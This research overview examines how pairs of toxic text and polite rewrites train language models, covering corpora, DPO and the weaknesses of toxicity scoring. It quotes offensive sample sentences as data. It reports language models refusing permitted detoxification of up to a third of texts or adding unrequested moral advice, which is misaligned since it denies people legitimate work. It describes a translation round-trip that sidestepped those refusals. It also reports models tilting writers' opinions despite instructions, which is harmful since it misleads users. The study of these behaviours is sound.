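# Training language models on pairs of toxic text and its rewrite: what the pairs teach and how to test it

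## What a toxic–rewritten pair is and how a model learns from it

Text detoxification means rewriting a rude or abusive text to remove its toxicity while keeping its meaning. Researchers took it up in the late 2010s as an alternative to deleting offensive posts, and much of the work now uses paired sentences. *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) published a collection of more than 12,000 toxic English sentences from the internet, each with one to three rewrites by crowd workers. For example, a crowd worker rewrote "so why would anyone believe this moron?" as "so why would anyone believe this person?" The two sentences form a toxic–rewritten pair. A dataset of such pairs is called a parallel corpus, unlike a dataset in which the toxic and harmless texts are not matched.

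The two sentences differ by a single word, and a model can learn from that difference in several ways. Logacheva and colleagues wanted a rewriting system, so they trained BART, a pretrained model that reads one text and writes another, with the toxic sentence as the input and the polite one as the target. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each word of the target, much as in machine translation.

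The pair can also train a classifier if it is split into two labelled examples, with the "moron" sentence marked toxic and the "person" sentence marked non-toxic. Because the two sentences share their topic and nearly all their words, the difference in label depends on what the crowd worker changed. The project page *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* recommends a similar approach, using crowd workers' judgments of whether a text is offensive as extra training data for toxicity classifiers.

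Preference training uses both texts in a pair, but does not give the model the toxic one as input to rewrite. The polite sentence is labelled as chosen and the toxic one as rejected, and the model learns to favour the polite one. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, did this with pairs that the models had made themselves. Each model wrote a text, checked it for toxicity and rewrote what it judged toxic. The researchers then trained it to prefer the rewrite to its first attempt. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox.

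None of this data existed when *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi, 2018) introduced the task. The paper had only unpaired sentences, including about 224,000 offensive and 7.1 million inoffensive ones from Reddit. Its model rewrote an offensive sentence, a classifier judged the result, and the model then had to turn the rewrite back into the original, which discouraged it from discarding the content. The model tended to swap single words, sometimes absurdly, as in the output "what big century are you living in?" *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (Tran, Zhang and Soleymani, 2020) followed with a pipeline for removing profanity, again without pairs. The first parallel corpora, ParaDetox and the smaller APPDIA, appeared in 2022. For APPDIA, expert sociolinguists annotated Reddit comments. Corpora in other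 languages followed, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) also lists a set of 16,000 pairs that language models wrote.

### Rude words and harmful messages

Melnyk and colleagues warned that methods like theirs could work only where changing or removing a few words was enough to remove the offence, and would fail where people used ordinary words offensively. Later work makes the same distinction between explicit toxicity, which contains insults, slurs or swearing, as the "moron" sentence does, and implicit toxicity, which does not. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that contains no word a filter could catch but describes a group of people as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else".

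A model trained on these pairs might learn wording cues, which are surface features that often accompany harm but are not the harm itself. Swear words are the obvious example. In ParaDetox, a crowd worker rewrote a Reddit comment that used a swear word to praise a ham sandwich as "Dude ham sandwich is good," though the original insulted nobody. Names of groups can also be cues. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early toxicity classifier that marked "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity.

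A harmful message, by contrast, lies in what a text says or asks for, so polite rewording doesn't remove it. A request for help poisoning a neighbour is still harmful when it is worded courteously. Logacheva and colleagues encountered this problem with the sentence "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists". The claim itself is offensive, so no rewrite could remove the offence without changing the meaning. They preferred to leave such cases out of the corpus.

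The "moron" pair falls between the sandwich pair and the racists pair. "Moron" is both a rude word and an insult aimed at a person, so deleting it removes some of the harm along with the rudeness. The rewrite keeps the doubt about someone's credibility, which is fair comment. From this pair alone, a model could equally well learn not to demean people or not to write "moron".

Testing whether a model trained on such pairs has learned what makes a text harmful, or only which words to avoid, requires texts that are harmful but politely worded, or harmless but rudely worded. "It must be restful to have so few thoughts" is an example of the first kind, and the comment about the sandwich is an example of the second. A model that learned only wording will pass the insult and flag the sandwich comment, while one that learned harm will do the reverse. Similarly, a rewriting system that learned only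 wording will leave the insult unchanged and clean up the sandwich comment, and a text generator that learned only wording will stop swearing but still produce politely worded contempt. Both kinds of model treat the "moron" sentence the same way, so no number of similar test sentences can tell them apart. Real models may well rely on wording for some kinds of harm and not for others.

Most builders of these corpora claimed only to change wording. *MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024), which extended the collection to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, deliberately included only explicit toxicity and described the task as paraphrasing from a rude to a neutral style. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), which covers nine languages, defines toxicity as vulgar or profane language. The underlying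 message may be toxic or neutral but must not involve deep insult or hatred. By that definition the sandwich comment is toxic, and a rewriting system only needs to learn wording. Learning only wording becomes a problem when someone uses the same pairs to build a hate speech detector or make a chatbot harmless. Even for rewriting, *Text Detoxification* (2025), which trains a system by reinforcement learning, reports weak handling of implicit toxicity and attributes this mainly to the lack of implicit examples in the training data.

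### How preference training uses a pair

The usual method for training on chosen and rejected texts is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO combines into one stage the two stages of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the first, developers use people's choices between responses to train a reward model, which scores responses. In the second, they train the language model to earn high scores without changing too much from its original behavior.

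The derivation starts from a standard assumption about choices, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, Rafailov and colleagues then use a known result about the second stage. The best model under a penalty for drifting is the original model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Solved for the reward, this gives

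$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is awkward to compute, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it vanishes when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What is left is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

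$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the rewrite) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the toxic text). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure the change in each response's log-probability relative to the frozen copy, and $m$ is the margin between them.

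Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $\Delta_w$, $\Delta_l$ and the margin are all 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the "person" sentence by 2 and lowers that of the "moron" sentence by 3, both relative to the frozen copy. The margin becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474. The rewrite is now about seven times as likely as before and the toxic text about a twentieth as likely. But because $\beta$ is 0.1, the implied probability that the rewrite is preferred rises only from 50% to 62%.

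The loss depends on the gap between the two texts, not on the level of either. If the rewrite's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the toxic text's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5. The size of each update also depends on the gap, so pairs the model still ranks wrongly get more weight than pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. A simpler method without it, which only raised the probability of chosen texts and lowered that of rejected texts, produced summaries that degenerated into repeating the word "when".

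The DPO loss is computed from two probabilities, and nothing in its formula refers to toxicity. In the "moron" pair, the two sentences are identical until the last word, so the earlier words cancel and the swapped word accounts for nearly the whole margin. This is one reason to suspect that DPO may teach cues.

Pairs from a parallel corpus also fit DPO imperfectly. DPO needs two responses to one prompt, but sentences from ParaDetox come without a prompt, so the trainer has to supply one. DPO also works best when the responses come from the reference model itself. When they do not, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen texts. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, avoided the missing-prompt problem by not using rewrites. They had the language model GPT-2 continue the same Wikipedia sentence twice,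 once normally and once while steered towards toxicity, and used the normal continuation as the chosen response. The two continuations may therefore differ in meaning as well as toxicity.

### The measuring instruments

Most experiments on such pairs use a few common tools, which vary in how much they measure wording versus harm. The most widely used is the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and researchers often count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that tends to drive people out of a conversation. The service is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it closes after December 31, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February.

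Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to test text generators in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, spread evenly over four bands of Perspective score, and cut each in half. A language model continues each first half 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the harmless ones.

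ToxiGen contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, which Hartvigsen and colleagues generated with the language model GPT-3. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slur, and each group appears about equally often in both halves, so neither swear words nor group names reveal the label. This makes ToxiGen much better for separating the two predictions, but what it tests depends on how researchers use it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took their prompts from ToxiGen but scored the models' responses with Perspective.

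This matters because Perspective's scores depend heavily on wording. Gehman and colleagues noted that toxicity detectors rely too much on swear words and slurs, although their own judgments matched Perspective's on 88% of a small sample of web documents and 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In the research they review, it systematically misses implicit hate and flags slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. A language model would therefore look much improved on RealToxicityPrompts whether it had learned to avoid harm or only to avoid certain words. A lower Perspective score is good evidence that training changed the model, but it does little to show which of these the model learned.

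Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. After the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements, though Hartmann and colleagues have released stored scores for 5.9 million texts.

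Evidence on the two predictions has to come from several kinds of study. Audits of the corpora show what crowd workers changed, and so what a model could learn. Comparisons of rewriting systems show how much of that a model reproduces. Theory, and experiments in which researchers plant irrelevant cues in the training data, show when preference training teaches a model the wrong feature. Training experiments with classifiers, text generators and chatbots test what happens with real data, and researchers examine model internals to find what training changed. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which alarming wording and harmful intent appear separately, as in the sandwich and polite insult examples.

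## What the pairs contain: audits of the corpora

A model trained on pairs of toxic text and its rewrite can learn only from the differences between the two. Counting those differences is therefore an easy first check on which signals a corpus offers, such as how often a rewriter deleted a swear word or took out a threat. But counting cannot establish which signals a model will use, because one edit often removes several at once, as when "moron" becomes "person".

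An audit also has to look at what is missing from a corpus. If its builders discarded every sentence whose harm lies in its message, the remaining pairs give a model no examples of such harm to learn from.

### The ParaDetox pipeline

ParaDetox is the best documented of these corpora, and several later ones follow its procedure. Logacheva and colleagues began with 7,000 sentences each from Jigsaw, Reddit and Twitter. Jigsaw had released its comments for a classification contest, and Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi had collected the Reddit and Twitter sentences for the paper that introduced the task. Logacheva and colleagues trained a classifier on about a million Jigsaw sentences and chose only sentences it rated toxic with confidence above 0.8. They also chose only sentences of 5 to 20 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), which are easier to rewrite.

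The researchers asked three crowd workers to rewrite each sentence so that it "does not sound offensive and its meaning stays the same". Other workers then saw each rewrite next to its original and judged whether the two meant the same. If a rewrite passed, workers saw it without the original and answered "Does this text contain offenses or swear words?" In each check, three to five people judged each item. The researchers combined their answers with a statistical method that gives more weight to people who usually agree with the others, and accepted only verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

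The payment rules probably shaped the rewrites. Writers earned $0.02 for a page of five sentences, and only for rewrites that passed both checks. Answering "I can't rewrite" earned money only if at least one other worker gave the same answer. The safest way to get paid was to remove only the offending word, since each further change risked failing the meaning check. Logacheva and colleagues gave no special instructions about editing, yet found that workers often made the smallest change needed.

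Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 have at least one accepted rewrite, and the corpus contains 20,437 rewrites in all. The whole collection cost $811.55.

### What the workers changed

An accepted rewrite differs from its original by 1.36 edits on average. An edit here is the deletion, insertion or replacement of one word or of several adjacent words. Logacheva and colleagues sorted the edits by whether they touched a common swear word:

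| Type of edit | Reddit | Twitter | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word deleted | 19% | 15% | 2.3% |
| Swear word replaced | 9.1% | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| Other words deleted | 26% | 23% | 30% |
| Other words replaced | 41% | 47% | 60% |
| Words inserted | 5.7% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

According to the paper's table, common swear words account for about 28% of edits in Reddit text, 22% in Twitter text and 3% in Jigsaw comments. The paper's prose instead gives 22% for Reddit and 30% for Twitter. The table is more reliable, since its figures for each source add up to about 100%. Weighted by the number of edits from each source, the share for the whole corpus is about a fifth.

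A fifth sounds low for a corpus in which most of the published examples contain swearing. It understates the role of rude words because the researchers counted only a short list of the most common swear words and their variants. "Moron" isn't on the list, so replacing it with "person" counts as a change to other words. The 3% for Jigsaw may therefore only mean that people in those comments insulted each other with words like "moron" and "stupid". It doesn't mean that the Jigsaw pairs teach a model about harmful messages.

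The category of other words also includes changes that have nothing to do with toxicity. Workers often corrected capitals, punctuation and typing errors, such as "dont" for "don't", and replaced colloquial phrases with standard ones. The rewrites are also shorter, averaging 10.4 tokens against 12.1 for the originals. A classifier could therefore tell some of the originals from the rewrites by checking apostrophes and sentence length. Not every rewrite is tidier, though, and one worker misspelt "pressure" where the original had it right.

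One published pair shows how these signals mix. The original is "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty", and the rewrite replaces "some idiots" with "Some people". As in the "moron" pair, this removes both the rude word and the contempt. The rewrite also capitalizes the first word, so a model could learn from this pair to start sentences with a capital letter.

Some workers even replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. Logacheva and colleagues infer that these workers considered any sensitive topic inappropriate. Such pairs are misleading in a different way, since a model could learn from them that any mention of death makes a sentence worse.

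The rewrites may also resemble translated text, which tends to differ in vocabulary and syntax from text that people write from scratch. Logacheva and colleagues suggest this as a hypothesis but did not test it. If they are right, a classifier trained on the pairs learns little about what ordinary harmless writing looks like, because all its harmless examples are rewrites of toxic text.

### What the workers could not rewrite

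Workers who chose "I can't rewrite" could give a reason: the text was meaningless, it was not offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning. The paper's appendix lists sentences that no worker who tried could rewrite, and the sentences differ greatly from one reason to another.

The group with toxic content includes "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". It contains no swear word or insulting name. Its harm lies entirely in the claim, so a faithful rewrite would repeat the harm. Workers found "this idea seems to be a rather ignorant one" harmless, but the classifier had rated it toxic with high confidence, perhaps because of the word "ignorant". They also found "youre implying, therefore, that women ought to stay away from all black men" harmless. Its writer seems to be objecting to someone else's prejudice.

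A test needs sentences like these to distinguish a model that learned harm from one that learned wording. Leaving them out makes sense for a rewriting corpus, because a sentence without a rewrite cannot form a pair, but it leaves the corpus with the fewest examples where harm does not depend on wording. The 8,390 sentences that dropped out also include nonsense and sentences whose rewrites failed a check, so not all of them were harmful in content.

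The meaning check has a similar effect because it rejects any rewrite that workers think has changed what the sentence says. The remaining pairs therefore keep roughly the same message and differ in wording. But the check is not strict. Workers accepted "You are taking credit for something I wanted to do" as equivalent to a sentence that opened by swearing at the person, so they must have treated the abuse as style and the complaint as meaning. Most detoxification research makes the same division, which works well as long as the abuse carries no message of its own.

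### Other languages

For *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva and colleagues followed the same pipeline. The Russian part has 11,200 rewrites of 8,500 sentences, the Ukrainian part has 4,661 rewrites of 2,122 sentences, and the Spanish part has 565 rewrites of 337 sentences. Native speakers checked 100 pairs in each language and found fewer than 10% unsuitable.

The paper leaves out implicit toxicity because the message itself is toxic, which is also why nobody could rewrite the sentence about feminists. A larger budget would not have removed this limit. Dementieva and colleagues say researchers would need a more sophisticated definition of detoxification to handle sarcasm or racism.

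The way the team found its starting texts reinforced this choice. No Ukrainian toxicity dataset existed, so they searched a collection of tweets for words from a list of obscenities. Every toxic sentence in a corpus collected this way therefore contains a wording cue. They also advise keeping only sentences in which toxic keywords make up less than half of the text, so that some content remains after the keywords are removed.

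The later extension to nine languages, *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. Here native speakers wrote the rewrites, usually two or three per language. The released version has 1,000 pairs for each language, 400 for training and 600 for testing. Dementieva and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe how each toxic text had become its rewrite, and counted the types of edit. Deletions make up 60% of edits in Spanish but 14% in Chinese, where 84% are rephrasings. In English, 27% are deletions, 60% rephrasings and 13% insertions. The researchers conclude that local edits with fluent substitutes are generally enough.

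The same audit lists the most frequent toxic keywords, some of which are names for groups of people. The top five for German include a word for asylum seekers, and the top five for Chinese include a slang word for gay men. If such words appear mostly in the toxic halves of the pairs, a model could learn to treat any mention of a group as toxic, as the early classifier did with "I am a gay man". Native speakers agreed with 98% of GPT-4's descriptions and keywords, but noticed that it was oversensitive to certain words. Some of the listed words may therefore be less toxic in context than their inclusion suggests.

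### Expert rewriters

*APPDIA* (Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, 2022) used sociolinguists instead of crowd workers to rewrite comments that Reddit moderators had removed. More than 60% of removed comments seemed to have broken forum rules unrelated to toxicity, so the researchers kept only those that a classifier also marked as offensive. Three experts, paid $30 an hour, produced 1,981 pairs from the roughly 5,800 comments that remained. Each pair comes with the comment or post that the original replied to, which could serve as the prompt that preference training needs and ParaDetox lacks.

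The experts' instructions distinguished two kinds of change. A local change removes or substitutes offensive words, so that "because you're an idiot" becomes "because you're not competent". If that is impossible or leaves the comment offensive, the expert makes a global change by rephrasing the whole text. For example, one comment calls on protesters to drag a politician out of his home for a public trial. The rewrite still says that peaceful protest won't work and asks for a trial, but it leaves out the call to drag him from his home.

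The original in the second example has little swearing, and the expert mainly removed a threat of violence. Atwell and colleagues count threats as a form of offensiveness, alongside insults, profanity and hate speech, so at least some pairs in their corpus change the harmful message as well as the wording. The local example, in contrast, keeps the insult and makes it politer. A model that learned from it would replace "idiot" with "not competent" and keep the low opinion of the other person.

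The experts discarded comments that they could not make inoffensive without changing the intent, which affected where the pairs come from. Political forums supplied 1,299 pairs, while two forums on gender supplied only 37. Atwell and colleagues attribute the small number to the gender forums' lower traffic and to their removed comments, which were often too toxic to rewrite without changing the intent.

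They also ran their classifier over the finished rewrites, and it marked only 68% as inoffensive. Some of the remaining 32% may still be offensive, but the classifier also flagged the harmless sentence "a rape victim should not be the one to blame". A classifier with this weakness had selected the original comments, so it probably let in harmless comments on sensitive subjects and missed some offensive ones that used ordinary words. The experts could discard the harmless comments but never saw the offensive ones that the classifier had missed.

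The share of starting texts that received a rewrite varies a great deal between the corpora:

| Corpus and source | How the builders chose the starting texts | Starting texts | Texts with a rewrite | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, Jigsaw | Toxicity labels and a classifier | 7,000 | 3,054 | 44% |
| ParaDetox, Reddit | Toxicity labels and a classifier | 7,000 | 4,947 | 71% |
| ParaDetox, Twitter | Toxicity labels and a classifier | 7,000 | 4,609 | 66% |
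| MultiParaDetox, Russian | Toxicity labels | 30,000 | 8,500 | 28% |
| MultiParaDetox, Ukrainian | List of obscene words | 2,700 | 2,122 | 79% |
| MultiParaDetox, Spanish | Hate speech labels and keywords | 720 | 337 | 47% |
| Nine-language corpus, German | Offence and hate speech labels | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Nine-language corpus, Hindi | Offence and profanity labels | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Nine-language corpus, Amharic | Offence labels | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
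| Nine-language corpus, Arabic | Existing datasets of abuse and hate speech | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Nine-language corpus, Chinese | Toxic words and a classifier | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |
| APPDIA, Reddit | Removal by moderators and a classifier | about 5,800 | 1,981 | 34% |

The share of texts that got a rewrite is highest for Ukrainian and Chinese, where the builders searched for toxic words. In ParaDetox, the share was much higher for the two sources with the most swearing than for Jigsaw. Where builders started from labels for offence or hate speech, often fewer than half of the texts got a rewrite. The comparison is rough, since the teams had different rules and may have stopped at a target, as the round figures for Amharic and Chinese suggest. Still, it fits the explanation Dementieva and colleagues give for the low Spanish share, which is that the input came largely from hate speech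 data. A text is less likely to end up in a parallel corpus the more its harm lies in its message.

### Pairs written by machines

Because human rewriting is slow and reading abuse all day is unpleasant, several teams have used language models instead. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for all three tasks that crowd workers had done for ParaDetox: rewriting, checking the meaning and checking for toxicity. They first rebuilt ParaDetox this way, producing 19,726 pairs, and then built ParaDeHate from hate speech, which the human corpora had mostly avoided.

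The corpus was built from 11,905 posts in four existing datasets. Posts from the largest dataset were included only if annotators from five regions of the world had all labelled them as hate speech. The model at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of the posts, about a third. A second prompt with more detailed instructions produced rewrites for 474 of them, and the finished corpus has 8,276 pairs.

Subtracting the 4,103 refusals from 11,905 and adding back the 474 gives exactly 8,276, so the meaning and toxicity checks cannot have rejected any rewrites. In ParaDetox, the same two checks rejected a great many. GPT-4o-mini may write better than hurried crowd workers, or it may judge its own rewrites too leniently. In the rebuilt ParaDetox, Yuan and colleagues compared its verdicts with automatic measures and found substantial agreement on toxicity (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect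 agreement) but only moderate agreement on meaning (0.55).

The leniency matters because removing the hate from a hateful post usually changes its message, and a strict meaning check should reject such a rewrite. A rewrite that keeps the message is still hateful, only more polite. ParaDeHate presumably contains both kinds of pair. Pairs that drop the hate would be valuable because they show a model harm being removed from the content as well as the wording, but finding out how common they are would require reading a sample. One indirect sign is that deleting listed toxic words makes 81% of ParaDetox's test sentences acceptable to a toxicity classifier but only 65% of ParaDeHate's, even though the classifier had already accepted 31% of ParaDeHate's sentences unedited. Rude words evidently explain less of the difference between the toxic text and its rewrite in ParaDeHate.

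Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, used nine open models to produce 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They split texts that people had labelled toxic into sentences and kept only the sentences in which Perspective found a toxic passage. Each model rewrote these sentences after seeing a few examples. The researchers used a separate classifier to remove refusals and discarded any rewrite that had not cut the toxicity score by at least half. They then chose the remaining rewrite with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

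Toxicity scores thus determine which sentences enter the corpus and which rewrites stay in it. If those scores depend mainly on wording, as research on Perspective suggests, the pairs will differ mainly in wording. The researchers' own word count is consistent with this for one language, Russian. The toxic halves of the 4,000 Russian pairs contain 4,467 words from a list of toxic vocabulary, and the rewrites contain 14. The Spanish counts are 2,089 and 27, or about one listed word for every two toxic sentences, so many Spanish sentences must be toxic in some other way or use toxic words that the list lacks. The German count, 323 against 102, is not very informative because the German list has only 247 words. Moskovskiy and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, cover only explicit toxicity.

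To guide the models, the researchers used human-written pairs that they had selected by score. In one German example, a comment that calls Asians "freaks" and not human becomes one that calls them unbelievable and almost superhuman. A similarity score can easily miss this reversal because most of the words stay the same, and a model that imitates the example learns to turn contempt into praise. In a Russian example, a call to impale somebody's husband becomes a call to punish him severely, which teaches a model to put a threat more mildly.

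Translating or mining pairs takes even less work. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, needed data for six languages that had no parallel corpus, including Japanese and Tatar. They machine-translated all 3,600 human training pairs from the nine-language corpus into each language, which gave 21,600 new pairs. They then added rewrites by their own model, and after cleaning had about 18,000 pairs in 15 languages. The contest they built the system for again excluded sarcasm and coded hate speech, so translation spreads the limits of the original pairs to new languages. Dementieva and colleagues also point out in *MultiParaDetox* that Russian and Ukrainian have many toxic expressions with no direct equivalent in English, so a corpus translated from English never contains them.

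Logacheva and colleagues mined pairs from ParaNMT, a large collection of English paraphrases made by machine translation, by looking for pairs in which their classifier rated one sentence toxic and the other harmless. Crowd workers checked 6,000 of the 500,000 candidates and accepted 1,393. These pairs differ by 2.54 edits on average, nearly twice as many as in ParaDetox, and common swear words account for only about 3% of the edits. Nobody wrote the harmless sentence to remove an offence, so much of the difference between the two sentences is accidental. As a result, any single cue is less dominant, but the toxic difference is harder to pick out from the others.

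### Which texts refusals remove

ParaDeHate lost 3,629 posts, 30% of its source material, because GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these posts may be meaningless or impossible to detoxify, and compare them to the sentences that human workers skipped in ParaDetox. The comparison is doubtful. A human worker had to choose "I can't rewrite", could give a reason, and was paid for that answer only if another worker agreed. A model may refuse simply because the text is hateful, even when it is asked to make the text harmless.

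A later study by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026), asked nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, to detoxify the toxic texts in ParaDetox and in two of the datasets behind ParaDeHate. It counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or added unrequested moral advice. The models refused between 3.7% and 20.1% of the texts in ParaDetox, and up to 32.5% of those in HateXplain, a dataset that contains many names of social groups.

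A toxicity classifier rated the refused texts as more toxic than average in most cases. About 60% of the refused texts from ParaDetox contained a swear word, compared with about 20% of those from HateXplain. Im and colleagues conclude that swearing triggers refusals less than overall toxicity does. That may be true, but these percentages alone don't establish it, because they don't show how common swearing is in each full dataset and because the classifier's toxicity score may itself respond to swear words.

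The evidence on topics is stronger, because here the researchers did compare refused texts with the full datasets. They divided each target category's share of the refused texts by its share of all texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Suppose 10% of the posts in a collection concern nationality, and refusals remove 30% of the collection, as in ParaDeHate. With a ratio of 1.63, about 16% of the removed posts would concern nationality, and the topic's share of the remaining posts would fall to about 7%, making it noticeably less common in the training pairs.

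Im and colleagues also found a way to avoid most refusals. They translated the English texts into Chinese, had a model detoxify them and translated the results back, which lowered the refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%. Most of the refused texts therefore did get some rewrite, which suggests that they were not impossible to detoxify. The refusal rate does not measure whether those rewrites keep the original meaning, and for the most hateful texts they probably should not.

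Using several models also reduces the loss. In SynthDetoxM, a sentence that one model refused could still enter the corpus if another model rewrote it, so only texts that all nine models refused or failed to detoxify had to be left out. But the filter on toxicity scores still favours sentences that rewording can fix.

### The style that a rewriting model leaves behind

When a model writes only the harmless half of each pair, anything typical of its prose becomes a possible cue to which half is harmless. Moskovskiy and colleagues noticed that one of their models, Qwen 2.5, occasionally included Chinese text in its rewrites, which is one reason they filtered so strictly. Unrequested moral advice would be another cue if the builders of a corpus removed only outright refusals. Traits that run through the whole text are harder to filter. Yuan and colleagues trained one rewriting system on GPT-4o-mini's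 version of ParaDetox and another on the human version. The first wrote more fluently but kept less of the original meaning, so the two sets of rewrites evidently differ in style.

Models may also change the opinions in a text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models by having them draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, with explicit instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions, mostly in the same direction. For example, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts on feminism towards support, whether the writer was for or against it, and moved posts on atheism towards opposition. The researchers found these shifts even though they counted only posts that stayed on the writer's side of the question.

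That experiment tested general editing, not detoxification, and it measured opinion with classifiers that could score a more polished tone as a stronger view. But a detoxifying model receives much the same instruction, and toxic comments are often about politics. If the model moderates or tilts opinions while removing insults, the chosen half of each preference pair will lean in one direction, and preference training could teach that leaning along with politeness. Using several rewriting models, as SynthDetoxM does, would not solve this, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar shifts across model families.

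When the same model writes both halves of a pair, as in the pairs of Zhang and colleagues, both texts carry that model's habits, so its general style doesn't distinguish them. This avoids part of the problem, but a shift in opinion between the first draft and the rewrite could still distinguish them.

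## How well rewriting systems work: automatic scores and human judgment

Systems trained on pairs that differ mainly in wording should be good at changing wording, and the better ones are. But their ratings depend on whether people or automatic metrics evaluate them. Several methods get nearly the same automatic scores, while human raters find that some of them routinely change a sentence's meaning. Automatic toxicity scores are also a limited measure of harm, because the classifiers that grade the rewrites usually resemble the ones that selected the toxic sentences.

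### From deleting words to prompting a large model

The simplest rewriting system deletes every word that appears on a list of swear words and insults. It needs no training, but it leaves gaps in sentences and misses any insult that isn't on the list.

A 2018 method called delete, retrieve, generate removes the words that mark a sentence as toxic, finds a harmless sentence with similar content in a separate collection, and uses that sentence to build the output. Logacheva and colleagues tested a version that swaps toxic words for similar neutral ones and another that simply returns a harmless sentence from the collection. The retrieved sentences were non-toxic and fluent but often had little to do with the original.

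CondBERT, from 2021, hides the toxic words in a sentence and uses BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from their context, to replace them. It favours replacements that are harmless and close in meaning to the original words, but it must fill every gap, even where no harmless equivalent exists. ParaGeDi, from the same year, writes a whole new sentence. A paraphrasing model generates it word by word, while language models trained on toxic and harmless styles raise or lower the probability of each candidate word.

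None of these methods needs pairs, unlike the BART model trained on ParaDetox.

Large language models can attempt the task from instructions alone. Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024), in *GPT-DETOX*, asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase a sentence "by only replacing offensive, harmful, and swear words". In other prompts, they added up to ten toxic–rewritten pairs as examples, chosen at random, by a toxic word shared with the input, or by similarity to the input in meaning. The basic instruction covers only wording, so a model that followed it literally would leave a harmful message in place even if it recognized the harm.

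Logacheva and colleagues show what four systems made of the same toxic sentences. Two of the sentences contain no swear words:

| System | "your types of examples are idiotic" | "to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | your types of examples are | (no change) |
| CondBERT | your types of examples are very interesting | to suggest otherwise is not necessarily inflammatory |
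| ParaGeDi | Your types of examples are weird | Saying otherwise would be a bad thing |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | Your types of examples are not good | To suggest otherwise is inappropriate |

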